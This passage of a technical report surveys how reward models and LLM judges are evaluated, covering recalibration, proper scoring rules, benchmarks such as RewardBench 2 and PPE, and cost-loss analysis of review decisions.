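Testing many models or metrics makes it likely that some difference will look significant by chance. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Bisharat and colleagues made nine comparisons between a model trained on label shares and three others. After the correction, only one was still significant at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.009. The evaluator can avoid much of this loss of statistical power by naming one primary score and one main comparison before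 the test.

### Comparing models after the same recalibration

Poor calibration is often easy to fix, but improving resolution usually requires a better model. Scoring models both before and after recalibration separates the two problems. Recalibration should use the same method for every model, fitted to the same ratings, and none of those ratings should be in the test set.

Bisharat and colleagues did this with their Instagram comments, which annotators had labelled mild, moderate or severe. All the models started from the same language model. The adjustment was a Dirichlet map, which takes weighted sums of the logarithms of the predicted probabilities and converts the results back to probabilities. It has 12 parameters for three categories and would have 30 for five.

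| Trained on | Brier distance before | After the same map |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.294 | 0.144 |
| Majority label with 10% smoothing | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| Majority label, spread to nearby levels | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Annotators' label shares | 0.155 | 0.137 |

Before recalibration, training on label shares appeared to halve the error of training on majority labels, with a lead of 0.139. Recalibration reduced the lead to 0.007, so about 95% of the apparent advantage came from calibration that anyone with some spare ratings could have added to the weaker model. The remaining lead was small but probably real, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.010. Accuracy would not have revealed these differences, since all four models scored between 0.685 and 0.696 before recalibration on macro-F1, which gives the three levels equal weight.

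Bisharat and colleagues also traced where the improvement came from, starting with the model trained on majority labels.

| Step | Brier distance |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.294 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted to majority labels | 0.182 |
| Dirichlet map, fitted to majority labels | 0.164 |
| Dirichlet map, fitted to label shares | 0.144 |
| Training on label shares, then the same map | 0.137 |
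| Estimated noise floor | 0.069 |

The original model was far too confident, and adjusting a single number, the temperature, produced about 70% of the total improvement without using any information about disagreement. Bisharat and colleagues calculated that all the steps together closed 70% of the gap between the original model and the noise floor. Correcting the floor for small panels raises it to about 0.086, which increases the share of the gap closed to 75%.

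Replacing the 12-parameter map with a more flexible one, a small neural network of about a thousand parameters, lowered the distance only from 0.144 to 0.143, so most of the remaining error probably reflects differences between comments that the model fails to distinguish. Fitting the 12-parameter map to one label per comment worked as well as fitting it to all five, because its parameters are fitted to the whole dataset at once.

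The pattern held only partly on other data. On the irony dataset EPIC, temperature scaling closed 63% of the gap and the Dirichlet map added nothing. On ConvAbuse, which has five levels of abuse, temperature scaling closed 27% and the map only 22%. The evaluator should therefore use separate data to choose the type of adjustment, then apply that type to every model.

Bisharat and colleagues also report that training on label shares did not help with severe comments, where the recalibrated majority-label model scored better in six of the ten parts of the data. But they identified severe comments using the panel's own labels, which favours a model that predicts "severe" more often. The majority-label model classified 4.4% of comments as severe, compared with 3.5% for the model trained on label shares.

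### Fourteen benchmarks and two measures of distance

Lyu and colleagues made a broader comparison using language models that rate text, known as judges. Their method, human-residual steering (HRS), adds a small learned correction to the judge's internal activations at one layer without changing its weights. Unlike a recalibration map, the correction can use information about the text that the judge's original ratings don't reflect. They tested HRS on 14 benchmarks from eight families of datasets, including HelpSteer2, with Qwen2.5-7B as the main judge.

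Their main measure was Jensen–Shannon distance from the panel's histogram. They also scored forecasts against individual ratings, using the RPS for the 11 benchmarks with ordered marks and the Brier score for the other three. The lookup in the table predicts the same distribution for every item with the same top mark from the judge.

| Method | Jensen–Shannon, 14 benchmarks | RPS or Brier, 14 benchmarks | RPS, HelpSteer2 |
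|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 0.565 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| Lookup from the judge's top mark | 0.393 | 0.521 | 0.696 |
| Dirichlet map | 0.377 | 0.495 | 0.685 |
| HRS | 0.352 | 0.466 | 0.638 |

The methods rank in the same order on both measures, but the gains differ in size. The Dirichlet map cuts the average Jensen–Shannon distance by a third and the average RPS or Brier score by half. One reason is that Jensen–Shannon distance can't exceed 0.83, while the RPS on a five-mark scale can reach 4, so the distance compresses very large errors. On SummEval's fluency ratings, about 85% of which were a 5, the original judge's distance was 0.786, close to the limit. The map cut the distance by 63% and the RPS by 85%, from 1.618 to 0.247.

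Comparing HRS with the original judge would greatly exaggerate what steering adds. The lookup achieves about nine tenths of HRS's improvement over the judge in RPS or Brier score, using only the judge's most probable rating and how people usually rate items that get it. The fairest measure of HRS is its lead over the Dirichlet map, which is 0.029 on average and 0.047 on HelpSteer2. HRS beat every recalibration method on 12 of the 14 benchmarks by RPS or Brier score, and on 13 by Jensen–Shannon distance. The benchmarks are not all independent, since four are different ratings of the same SummEval summaries and four more come from one set of conversations.

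The two measures diverge more when used to compare training losses for HRS. Training with the RPS instead of cross-entropy lowered the average Jensen–Shannon distance on the ordered benchmarks from 0.389 to 0.370, with improvements on all 11. The average RPS improved by only 0.002, with better scores on eight benchmarks and worse scores on three. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the RPS is the better default loss for matching human distributions, but note that its advantage depends on the metric.

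The RPS result is the safer guide, because Jensen–Shannon distance can favour forecasts that are too narrow when panels are small, and most of these panels had three raters. Suppose 20% of people dislike a response. With three raters, a forecast of the true 20% has an expected Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.219, while a forecast that nobody will dislike it scores better, at 0.200. Training on CRPS, which is closely related to RPS, tends to narrow forecasts, so part of the reported 0.019 gain in Jensen–Shannon distance may come from this bias.

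Recalibration also depends on whose ratings the evaluator uses to fit it. Lyu and colleagues took seven benchmarks with five ordered marks and applied adjustments fitted on one benchmark to the others. The Dirichlet map's average RPS was 0.73, compared with 0.49 when it was fitted on the benchmark being tested. HRS went from 0.47 to 0.85, so it did better than the Dirichlet map when fitted on the benchmark being tested, but worse when fitted on a different one. An evaluator who wants to know how a model will perform for a new group of users should fit the adjustment on that group's ratings if the developer will also have them. Otherwise, the relevant score is that of the model as delivered.

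## What current reward model benchmarks measure

Developers usually compare reward models on public benchmarks, which test whether a model gives the best of several responses the highest score. Wang and colleagues evaluated their diffusion reward model, DRM, on five of these: RewardBench 2, PPE, RMB, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The main score on each is a form of accuracy.

On these benchmarks, a distributional reward model has to reduce its prediction for each response to one number. DRM averages its 32 samples over all 19 attributes, and OPRM takes the probability-weighted average of the marks from 1 to 9. The predicted spread has no effect on either score.

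### How the benchmarks build their items

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six subsets. About 70% of the prompts are previously unpublished requests that people typed into a chatbot. In five subsets, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones. A reward model earns a point if it scores the correct one highest, so guessing would earn 25% of the points.

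The method for deciding which response is correct differs by subset. For factuality, two language models judged which response was accurate, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the models disagreed. For precise instruction following, a program checks whether a response follows a rule such as "Answer without the letter u". For mathematics, the most common answer from a pool of models served as the reference, and a person verified every item. For safety, GPT-4o applied a written rubric on when a chatbot should refuse, and people checked the results. In the focus subset, the wrong responses answer a slightly altered version of the prompt. The sixth subset, Ties, has prompts with several correct answers. The final score is the unweighted average of the six subset scores, so the 102 Ties prompts have the same total weight as the 495 focus prompts.

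Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) has two parts. PPE Preference contains 16,038 pairs of responses judged by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. PPE Correctness contains 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, and 32 responses to each prompt.

The other three benchmarks also rely on a designated better response. RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and according to Malik and colleagues, a language model labels which response is better. A high score shows agreement with a language model, not directly with people. RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts, each with three better and three worse responses that vary in length and formatting, to test whether style causes the reward model to score worse content higher. JudgeBench has 620 pairs of responses, written by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which one response is objectively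 more correct.

### What the Ties subset tests

One prompt in the Ties subset is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. Part of the benchmark score depends on whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between the correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct answers.

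Suppose a model scores the seven colours between 4.6 and 5.0, and its highest score for a wrong answer is 2.0. It passes both checks, because the gap of 2.6 between right and wrong answers is larger than the range of 0.4 among the right ones. If the colours' scores ranged from 2.5 to 5.0, every colour would still score above every wrong answer, but the model would fail the second check because the range of 2.5 would be larger than the gap of 0.5.

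Ties uses the size of the score gaps as well as their order, so Malik and colleagues call it distribution-aware. They mean the distribution of one model's scores for different answers, whereas a rating distribution describes different people's ratings of one answer. A model that outputs a single number can get full marks on Ties. The distributional QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 83.2 and the single-number Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 82.6. Ties also does not test calibration, since multiplying all of a model's scores by ten would not change the result.

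Scores can also tie elsewhere in RewardBench 2, when language models rate each response from 1 to 10. If the correct response shares the top rating with one other, the model gets half a point. This rule accounts for ties in the model's ratings but does not measure whether people disagree about the responses.

The table shows what each benchmark's headline score tests. A benchmark may publish other statistics alongside it.

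| Benchmark | What decides the better response | Ordering | Calibration | Sharpness | Match to rating distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, five subsets | Correctness, rules or a rubric | Yes | No | No | No |
| RewardBench 2, Ties | Lists of right and wrong answers | Yes, plus score gaps | No | No | No |
| PPE Preference | Users' judgments | Yes | No | No | No |
| PPE Correctness | Checkable answers | Yes | No | No | No |
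| RMB | A language model's preference | Yes | No | No | No |
| RM-Bench | Correctness of content | Yes | No | No | No |
| JudgeBench | Objective correctness | Yes | No | No | No |

The LeWiDi-2025 competition does score predicted distributions, but its tasks concern irony, sarcasm and sentence meaning, not the quality of AI responses.

### The case for accuracy

When a prompt has a clear right answer, a benchmark doesn't need a panel of raters, so the result doesn't depend on who was on the panel. The tests also run quickly. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for a reward model with eight billion parameters.

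Accuracy can expose serious faults. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *WildReward* that Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a large reward model that outputs a single number, chose the better response 92.2% of the time at RM-Bench's easy level. At the hard level, where the worse response has the more appealing style, it did so 47.8% of the time, slightly less often than guessing would.

Accuracy also predicts how well a reward model picks the best of several candidate answers. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests covering mathematics, coding, factual recall and instruction following. They then selected the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The average quality of a reward model's top-scored responses had a correlation of 0.87 with its RewardBench 2 score. The researchers used a fairly weak language model to write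 the responses because stronger ones were right so often that the choice of reward model made little difference.

The correlation is this high partly because the reward models vary widely in quality. Malik and colleagues give detailed results for 17 models, including three they deliberately made poor by training them on flipped preferences. Among the other 14, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results is about 0.65. Most of the seven tests have right answers, so the result provides little evidence about responses people disagree about.

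RewardBench 2 scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Across the same 14 reward models, the correlation between the score and the quality of the chatbot trained with the reward model was about −0.72. One reward model scored 72.9 but raised the chatbot's average test result only from 54.1 to 54.5, while another scored 49.8 and raised it to 60.2. Malik and colleagues attribute this mainly to whether the reward model and the chatbot come from the same family of language models. They recommend copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using that model directly.

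### What filtering for agreed answers removes

Ordinary requests to chatbots often have no agreed best response. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators' preferences diverged on 24% of response pairs in HelpSteer2 and 39% in MultiPref, not counting pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences or saw a tie. Common causes included length, ambiguous prompts and formatting, such as whether to use a list. Formatting contributed to 32% of the disagreements they read in HelpSteer2 and 20% in MultiPref, and taste in creative writing contributed to 22% and 14%.

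RewardBench 2 avoids most such cases by design. When Malik and colleagues built the safety subset, they dropped the categories for subjective matters and underspecified requests. They also chose to test correctness rather than human preferences because preferences are subjective.

One argument for this filtering comes from Zhang and colleagues, who say that general tests of ability should use only items on which people largely agree, because otherwise they reward one taste over another. In MultiPref, a language model acting as judge picked a winner for 76% of the pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed, compared with 73% of the pairs on which they agreed. Zhang and colleagues also used a distributional reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real requests with a language model as judge. For 21 of these prompts, some responses complied and others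 refused, and the judge always preferred the ones that complied. For another six, one chatbot asked the user to clarify the request, and it lost five times.

Filtering removes the items that could test whether a distributional reward model predicts disagreement. If almost everyone agrees about every response in a test, a model that always predicts a narrow distribution around its score will look good. People may also disagree about items that have one correct answer. For example, half a panel might miss a subtle factual error, and a benchmark that records only the correct answer would not reveal this.

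A high score on correctness also doesn't guarantee agreement with people's preferences. QRM-Gemma-2-27B scored 76.7 on RewardBench 2 but only 52.3 on PPE Preference, where guessing would score 50. GPT-4o scored lower on RewardBench 2, at 64.9, but higher on PPE Preference, at 67.7. Malik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between the two benchmarks, but it falls to about 0.46 without the three deliberately poor models.

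### Calibration against a correct answer

Three papers have measured calibration on these benchmarks or on the original RewardBench, which consists of pairs. All three treat a designated label as the truth.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* groups OPRM's nine marks into three tiers: bad (1–3), normal (4–6) and good (7–9). The researchers compared the predicted tiers for RewardBench responses with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.72% for the language model before training, 10.62% for the basic OPRM, and 5.18% for OPRM with region flooding tuning, a further training step that steers each response into its labelled tier.

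This test closely matches the extra training, which used the same three tiers. Like ECE against a majority label, it can also penalize a correct forecast when readers are divided, because it allows only one correct tier per response. So the extra training makes the model better calibrated to the labels, but not necessarily better at predicting readers' ratings. It also reduced accuracy at ranking RewardBench pairs from 91.3% to 88.9%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

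WildReward, Peng and colleagues' model, learned from users' reactions in 186,000 real exchanges with chatbots. It predicts probabilities for four levels of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and combines them into an average score. To measure calibration, the researchers took the difference between the scores of two responses and converted it to a probability with

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × difference + b)))

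The parameters a and b were fitted on half of RM-Bench's normal-level data. On the other half, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, which predicts a single number. The response that RM-Bench labels as better was treated as the correct one. The four satisfaction probabilities affected the result only through their average, so the test could not show whether, for example, 20% of users reject a response when the model predicts 20%.

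What counts as a correct label depends on what the reward model is for. In WildReward's training data, some users complained when a chatbot correctly refused a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find these complaints and corrected about 572 labels. The correction raised the smaller WildReward model's score from 28.5% to 90.4% on RM-Bench prompts that a chatbot should refuse, but lowered it from 97.0% to 72.0% on safe prompts that it should answer. The correction is sensible if the aim is to reward proper behaviour, but a dataset for forecasting user satisfaction should keep the complaints, because those users were dissatisfied.

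Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, studied calibration for models that rank several options. They applied their approach to RewardBench 2 by converting a reward model's scores for the four responses into the probability that each is the best:

P(response i is best) = exp(rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(rⱼ)

This is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. Thies and colleagues left out the Ties subset because it has no single best response. Models with a low ECE tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for focus and safety and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake in mathematics or precise instruction following can make a whole response wrong, so a model's confidence predicts correctness less well on those tasks.

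The ECE in this test depends on the scale of the scores. If a model scores the correct response 1 and the others 0, its confidence is 48%. Multiplying its scores by three raises its confidence to 87% without changing its accuracy. A poor ECE may therefore mean only that the scores need rescaling.

### Why calibration to people is different

Suppose a user asks a factual question and gets two answers. A is correct, and B is wrong but better written. A model is 95% sure that A is correct, and 70% of readers would prefer A. Over a set of similar questions, a model that predicts 95% could be calibrated to correctness, but it would look overconfident when scored against readers' choices. A model that predicts 70% could be calibrated to readers' preferences, but it would look underconfident when scored against the correct answers.

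Checking the facts could raise a model's probability that A is correct to nearly 100%, but its forecast of readers' preferences should stay at 70%. Recalibrating a model on a benchmark of correct answers could therefore make it worse at predicting how people's preferences split.

Thies and colleagues mention one attempt to calibrate reward models to people. In 2025, Halpern and colleagues trained sets of reward functions so that the functions' combined prediction would match how annotators split on each pair.

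### Detecting diverging preferences

Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can identify pairs of responses that divide annotators. They used 500 pairs from each of HelpSteer2 and MultiPref that the models had not seen in training. A pair counted as divisive if annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions.

Their measure was the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen divisive pair a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair that isn't divisive. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For a single-number model, a smaller gap between the two rewards counts as a sign of disagreement. For a model that predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, the sign of disagreement is a low value of

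|μ(a) − μ(b)| − λ(σ(a) + σ(b))

with λ tuned on separate data. The researchers also trained a model that predicts probabilities for HelpSteer2's five marks. It scores each response by multiplying the probability of the lowest mark by that of the highest.

| Model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref AUROC | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
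| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 0.648 | 0.438 | 0.678 | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, DPL's training method | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues' method | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
| Probabilities for five marks | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

An accuracy benchmark would score the first and fourth models almost equally, but only the fourth does better than chance at finding disagreement. On HelpSteer2, the model that best detects divisive pairs, as measured by AUROC, is less accurate than either Bradley–Terry model, so someone choosing by accuracy would reject it.

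Single-number models fail because they often strongly favour one response even when annotators are divided. One such model, trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings, scored the two responses an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when they agreed on a tie.

An AUROC of 0.615 is still modest. About 11% of MultiPref pairs are strongly divisive. If an evaluator flagged the tenth of pairs with the highest disagreement scores from the model, only about a fifth of the flagged pairs would be strongly divisive, assuming the scores are normally distributed with equal spread among the strongly divisive pairs and among the rest.

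However, small panels make a high AUROC hard to reach. Suppose half of all pairs split the population 90/10, the other half split it 60/40, and a model perfectly distinguishes the two kinds. Panels of four would disagree on 34% of the 90/10 pairs and 84% of the 60/40 pairs. If every pair with a split panel counted as divisive, this perfect model would have an AUROC of only 0.76.

Like entropy correlation, the AUROC can't show whether a model predicts too little disagreement everywhere. The five-mark model's disagreement score can also miss disagreement. If half of people mark a response 2 and half mark it 4, the score is zero because nobody gives the response the lowest or highest mark.

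### What DRM's benchmark scores show

The average in the table covers six scores, because PPE's two parts count separately. LDL-Reward is another distributional model, and the last two models each output a single number.

| Model | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | RMB | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRM, 8B | 65.6 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 66.2 |
| URM, 8B | 73.9 | 60.2 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| QRM, 8B | 70.7 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 64.1 |
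| LDL-Reward, 27B | 72.5 | 62.4 | 67.9 | 67.0 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 66.5 | 60.6 | 64.6 | 62.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 81.2 | 76.9 |

DRM's lead of 0.1 over URM is too small to mean anything. DRM's score varies with the random samples it draws, and its average over ten runs was 65.9, slightly below URM's score. Its results also depend heavily on RMB, whose preferred responses come from a language model. Across the other five scores, URM averages 66.1 and DRM 63.9.

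Wang and colleagues consider the comparison with ArmoRM the best controlled, because DRM and ArmoRM used the same training data and underlying language model. DRM's 3.9-point lead is good evidence that its design can improve ranking, but not that its predicted distributions are right. The highest-scoring model in the table doesn't predict a distribution.

Tuning a model to rank responses more accurately may even make its distributions worse at predicting people's ratings. Wang and colleagues report that DRM scored 57.6 on RewardBench 2 with its sampler's guidance set to 1, which leaves the learned distribution undistorted, and 65.6 with guidance at 7, the setting they chose. Increasing the sampling steps from 10 to 100, which should normally make the sampler follow the learned process more closely, reduced the score from 65.6 to 49.4.

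### DRM against people's ratings

Wang and colleagues also measured the distance between DRM's output and the histograms of individual ratings in HelpSteer2, where a lower distance is better. The simplest of their reference forecasts was the overall rating frequencies, and another put all its probability on a single point.

| Attribute | Forecast | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | Manhattan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
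| Helpfulness | DRM | 0.804 | 0.215 | 0.907 |
| Helpfulness | Overall frequencies | 1.030 | 0.231 | 1.012 |
| Helpfulness | Single point | 1.032 | 0.254 | 1.407 |
| Correctness | DRM | 0.846 | 0.251 | 1.006 |
| Correctness | Overall frequencies | 1.019 | 0.224 | 0.994 |
| Correctness | Single point | 0.995 | 0.415 | 1.386 |

For helpfulness, DRM's predictions are closer to the panels' ratings than the overall frequencies are on all three distances, which suggests that DRM has learned something about how ratings differ between responses. For correctness, DRM is closer on Wasserstein distance, the result Wang and colleagues emphasize, but the overall frequencies are closer on the other two, even though they are the same for every response.

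The measures can disagree because only Wasserstein distance accounts for how far apart the marks are. Suppose everyone rates a response 4, and one model gives a rating of 3 a probability of 100%. The overall frequencies of the marks 0 to 4 are 5%, 10%, 15%, 30% and 40%.

| Forecast | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on 3 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Overall frequencies | 1.10 | 0.27 | 0.48 |

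The model does better on Wasserstein distance because its forecast is only one mark away, but worse on Jensen–Shannon divergence because it gives the correct mark no probability. DRM's results for correctness could have a similar cause if its distributions are in roughly the right place but too concentrated on the wrong marks. All three of Wang and colleagues' distances can also give a wrong forecast a better score than the true one when panels are as small as HelpSteer2's. In their results for correctness, even the single-point forecast, which predicts no disagreement, has a better Wasserstein distance than the overall frequencies.

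They also tested whether DRM predicts separate groups of ratings more often where people disagree. They sorted DRM's samples into ratings from 0 to 4 and called an output multimodal if the samples fell in separate regions of the scale. For helpfulness, DRM's output was multimodal for 37.6% of responses whose human ratings were within one point of each other. This rose to 55.5% where the ratings spanned at least two points and to 63.2% where people had given both low and high ratings. The results for correctness were almost the same, at 37.6%, 54.7% and 62.0%.

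DRM's multimodality therefore carries some information about disagreement, but it is a weak signal for any one response. Helpfulness ratings span at least two points for 43% of all responses, compared with 53% of those with multimodal output. The true relationship may be stronger, because small panels miss some disagreement. Even so, counting peaks doesn't test whether they are at the right ratings or contain the right shares of people.

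### What proper scores would add

Evaluators can already use PPE Preference to score predicted preference splits, because a proper scoring rule needs only one person's choice per pair. Suppose people split 74/26 on half the pairs and 50/50 on the rest. The table shows three models that all pick the more popular response where there is one, so each has an accuracy of 62%. The Brier score counts the squared error for only one response in each pair.

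| Probability given to the preferred response | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 74% or 50%, matching the split | 62% | 0.22 |
| 62% for every pair | 62% | 0.24 |
| 95% for every pair | 62% | 0.34 |

A model that predicted 50% every time would score 0.25, so the third model's probabilities are worse than that constant guess, despite its accuracy. The Brier score also separates the first two models, which are both calibrated, because only the first identifies which pairs people disagree on. It works for single-number models too, since the Bradley–Terry formula turns their scores into probabilities.

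On HelpSteer2, the evaluator could score DRM's samples against each person's rating with the ranked probability score (RPS), as Lyu and colleagues did for language model judges. A skill score would then show whether DRM predicts correctness ratings better than the overall rating frequencies do, and would avoid the bias that small panels cause in the other distances. Scoring DRM again after recalibration would show how much of its error comes from poor calibration, which high guidance may have caused, and how much comes from failing to tell responses apart.

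Proper scores would also improve tests with designated answers. A model that gives each of RewardBench 2's four responses a 25% chance of being the best has an ECE of zero if it breaks ties at random, because it is right 25% of the time. A model that is certain and always right also has an ECE of zero, but its Brier score is zero, while the first model's is 0.75. On these tests, the Brier score would measure how well a model predicts the designated answer, so a benchmark should report it separately from any score for predicting people's ratings.

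## Testing whether the predicted spread improves decisions

A distributional reward model can have an excellent RPS and still make no difference to a chatbot. In RLHF, developers train the chatbot to maximise its expected reward, and in best-of-N selection they keep the candidate response with the highest expected reward. Both methods use only the mean of each predicted distribution, so a developer might object that the rest of the distribution isn't worth testing.

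### When the mean is enough

The predicted spread does not improve decisions for anyone who cares only about the average rating. If each response's reward is a random draw from its distribution, the long-run average depends only on the means. Replacing every distribution with its mean would not change which candidate response is best or which chatbot the training should aim to produce. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) calls this the risk-neutral case.

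Learning a distribution may still improve the predicted mean. Wang and colleagues trained chatbots from the same starting point with different reward models. The one trained with DRM scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a conversation test, and the one trained with ArmoRM scored 71.5. But the training used only the average of DRM's samples, so the result doesn't show that the spread is useful.

The objection fails when low ratings do more harm than their effect on the average reflects. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 4, everyone gives response A a 3, while 80% of people give response B a 4 and 20% give it a 0. B has the higher mean, 3.2, so a company that wants the highest average rating should show B, but one that loses a customer after every 0 should show A. Even if the second company is indifferent to risk and wants only to lose as few customers as possible, it needs more than the mean, because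 its losses aren't proportional to the ratings.

This company could instead train a model to predict only the chance of a 0, which is enough for one fixed decision. A full distribution is more useful when several customers have different costs, or when the costs may change after training, because each new decision would otherwise need a new model.

The spread also can't show who is dissatisfied. The rating distribution is the same whether a different 20% of users dislike each response like B or the same 20% dislike all of them. In the first case, every user's ratings average 3.2 in the long run, while in the second, the same 20% get only bad responses. A company that wants to protect a minority can treat a wide spread as a warning, but it needs forecasts for separate groups to find out whether the same people are dissatisfied each time.

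### The cost-loss model

Weather services can use the cost-loss model to test whether a forecast helps someone make a decision. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to the early twentieth century. In it, a user can pay a cost C for protection or risk a loss L. If the chance of bad weather is q, going without protection costs qL on average, so the user should pay for protection when q is greater than C/L.

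The same rule can decide when a person should review a chatbot's response before a user sees it. If a review costs 1 and a response that the user finds bad costs 10, the company should review whenever the predicted chance of a bad rating exceeds 10%. Suppose the true chance is 15%. With a forecast of 5%, the company skips the review, at an expected cost of 1.5. With a forecast of either 20% or 90%, it reviews the response at a cost of 1, so the 90% forecast does no more harm at this threshold than the 20% forecast.

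The model assumes that a review always prevents the loss. Richardson shows that the rule also works for partial protection if L includes only the loss that the action prevents. If reviewers catch only 80% of bad responses, the preventable loss is 8 and the threshold rises to 12.5%. A company that especially fears large losses can use a threshold below C/L.

### Relative economic value

To judge a forecast's usefulness, Richardson compares the user's average expense in three situations:

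V = (E_ref − E_model) / (E_ref − E_perfect)

E_model is the average expense when the user acts on the forecasts. E_ref is the average expense of always protecting or never protecting, whichever is lower. E_perfect is the average expense if the user knew every outcome in advance. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the fixed policy, and a negative value means the user would do better to ignore the forecasts.

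Suppose 80% of responses are ordinary, with a 5% chance of a bad rating, and 20% are risky, with a 35% chance of one. Overall, 11% of ratings are bad. Reviewing everything costs 1 per response and reviewing nothing costs 1.1, so E_ref is 1. The table shows results for four models at the 10% threshold. The Brier score counts only the squared error for "bad".

| Forecast for ordinary / risky responses | What the company reviews | Average cost | Relative value | Brier score |
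|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 35% (the truth) | Risky responses | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.084 |
| 11% / 11% | Everything | 1.00 | 0 | 0.098 |
| 5% / 8% | Nothing | 1.10 | −0.11 | 0.098 |
| 1% / 90% | Risky responses | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.145 |

The last model has by far the worst Brier score, but it leads to the same reviews as the true probabilities. Even the true probabilities have a relative value of 0.45, because they are compared with a perfect forecaster, who knows which users will dislike each response. The last model's errors would matter if a review cost 5, which would raise the threshold to 50%. The model would still lead the company to review the risky responses, at an average cost of 1.40, while reviewing nothing would cost 1.10.

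An evaluator can calculate these losses from individual ratings. The loss is 1 for a reviewed response, 10 for an unreviewed response that the rater finds bad, and 0 for any other. The average must cover all the responses, not only the bad ones.

Weather forecasts provide a real-world comparison between single predictions and distributions. Richardson examined forecasts made five days ahead of whether more than 1 mm of rain would fall in a day. A single forecast was useless to users whose C/L was below 0.2 or above 0.6. Probabilities from an ensemble helped a much wider range of users and were more valuable to all of them. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, note that adding a distribution of typical past errors improves a single forecast, though the ensemble still does better. A comparison with a single-number reward model should likewise add a distribution of the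 model's typical past errors to its predictions.

A forecast can also have high value for some users when its overall skill is low. For rain above 20 mm in a day, which occurred about 2% of the time, the ensemble's Brier skill score was only 0.06, but its relative value was about 0.6 for the users it helped most, who had low cost-loss ratios. Low ratios seem to be common in practice, with estimates of 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Offensive responses may be similar, since they are rare and the harm from one is much greater than the effort of a review.

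Low thresholds are difficult for models that output few samples. Suppose 2% of people would find a response offensive, and a company reviews any response that more than 1% would find offensive. A set of 32 independent samples will include no "offensive" ratings about half the time, and the company will then skip a review it should make.

### From one threshold to a proper score

A company may not know its costs exactly, and a public benchmark serves many companies with different costs. Proper scores deal with this by averaging over thresholds. If an unreviewed bad response loses 1 and a review costs c, the threshold is also c. Compared with acting on a perfect forecast, reviewing a good response wastes c, and failing to review a bad one loses 1 − c.

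If the forecast is p and the response turns out bad, the company has made a mistake at every threshold above p. If the response turns out fine, it has made a mistake at every threshold below p. Averaging evenly over all thresholds gives

- bad response: ∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)² / 2
- good response: ∫₀ᵖ c dc = p² / 2

The average loss across all thresholds is half the squared error, so a better Brier score means a lower average loss. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) omits the factor of a half, which doesn't affect how models rank.

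Schervish's result, from 1989, extends this to every proper score for a yes/no event, with weights that differ from score to score. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) gives a short proof for smooth scores. Let s₁(p) be the penalty if the event happens and s₀(p) the penalty if it doesn't. When the true chance is t, the expected penalty t·s₁(p) + (1 − t)·s₀(p) must be lowest at p = t, so its slope there is zero:

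t·s₁′(t) + (1 − t)·s₀′(t) = 0

So s₀′(t)/t and −s₁′(t)/(1 − t) have the same value, which we call w(t). Raising the forecast slightly past t adds t·w(t) to the penalty if the event doesn't happen and removes (1 − t)·w(t) if it does. These are the losses from a decision with threshold t, weighted by w(t).

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weight as the chance of facing a decision with that threshold multiplied by the amount at stake. In his example, whether the chance of a house fire is 1% or 0.01% greatly affects how much insurance is worth buying, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters. The log score gives heavy weight to both differences, so it only partly fits this decision.

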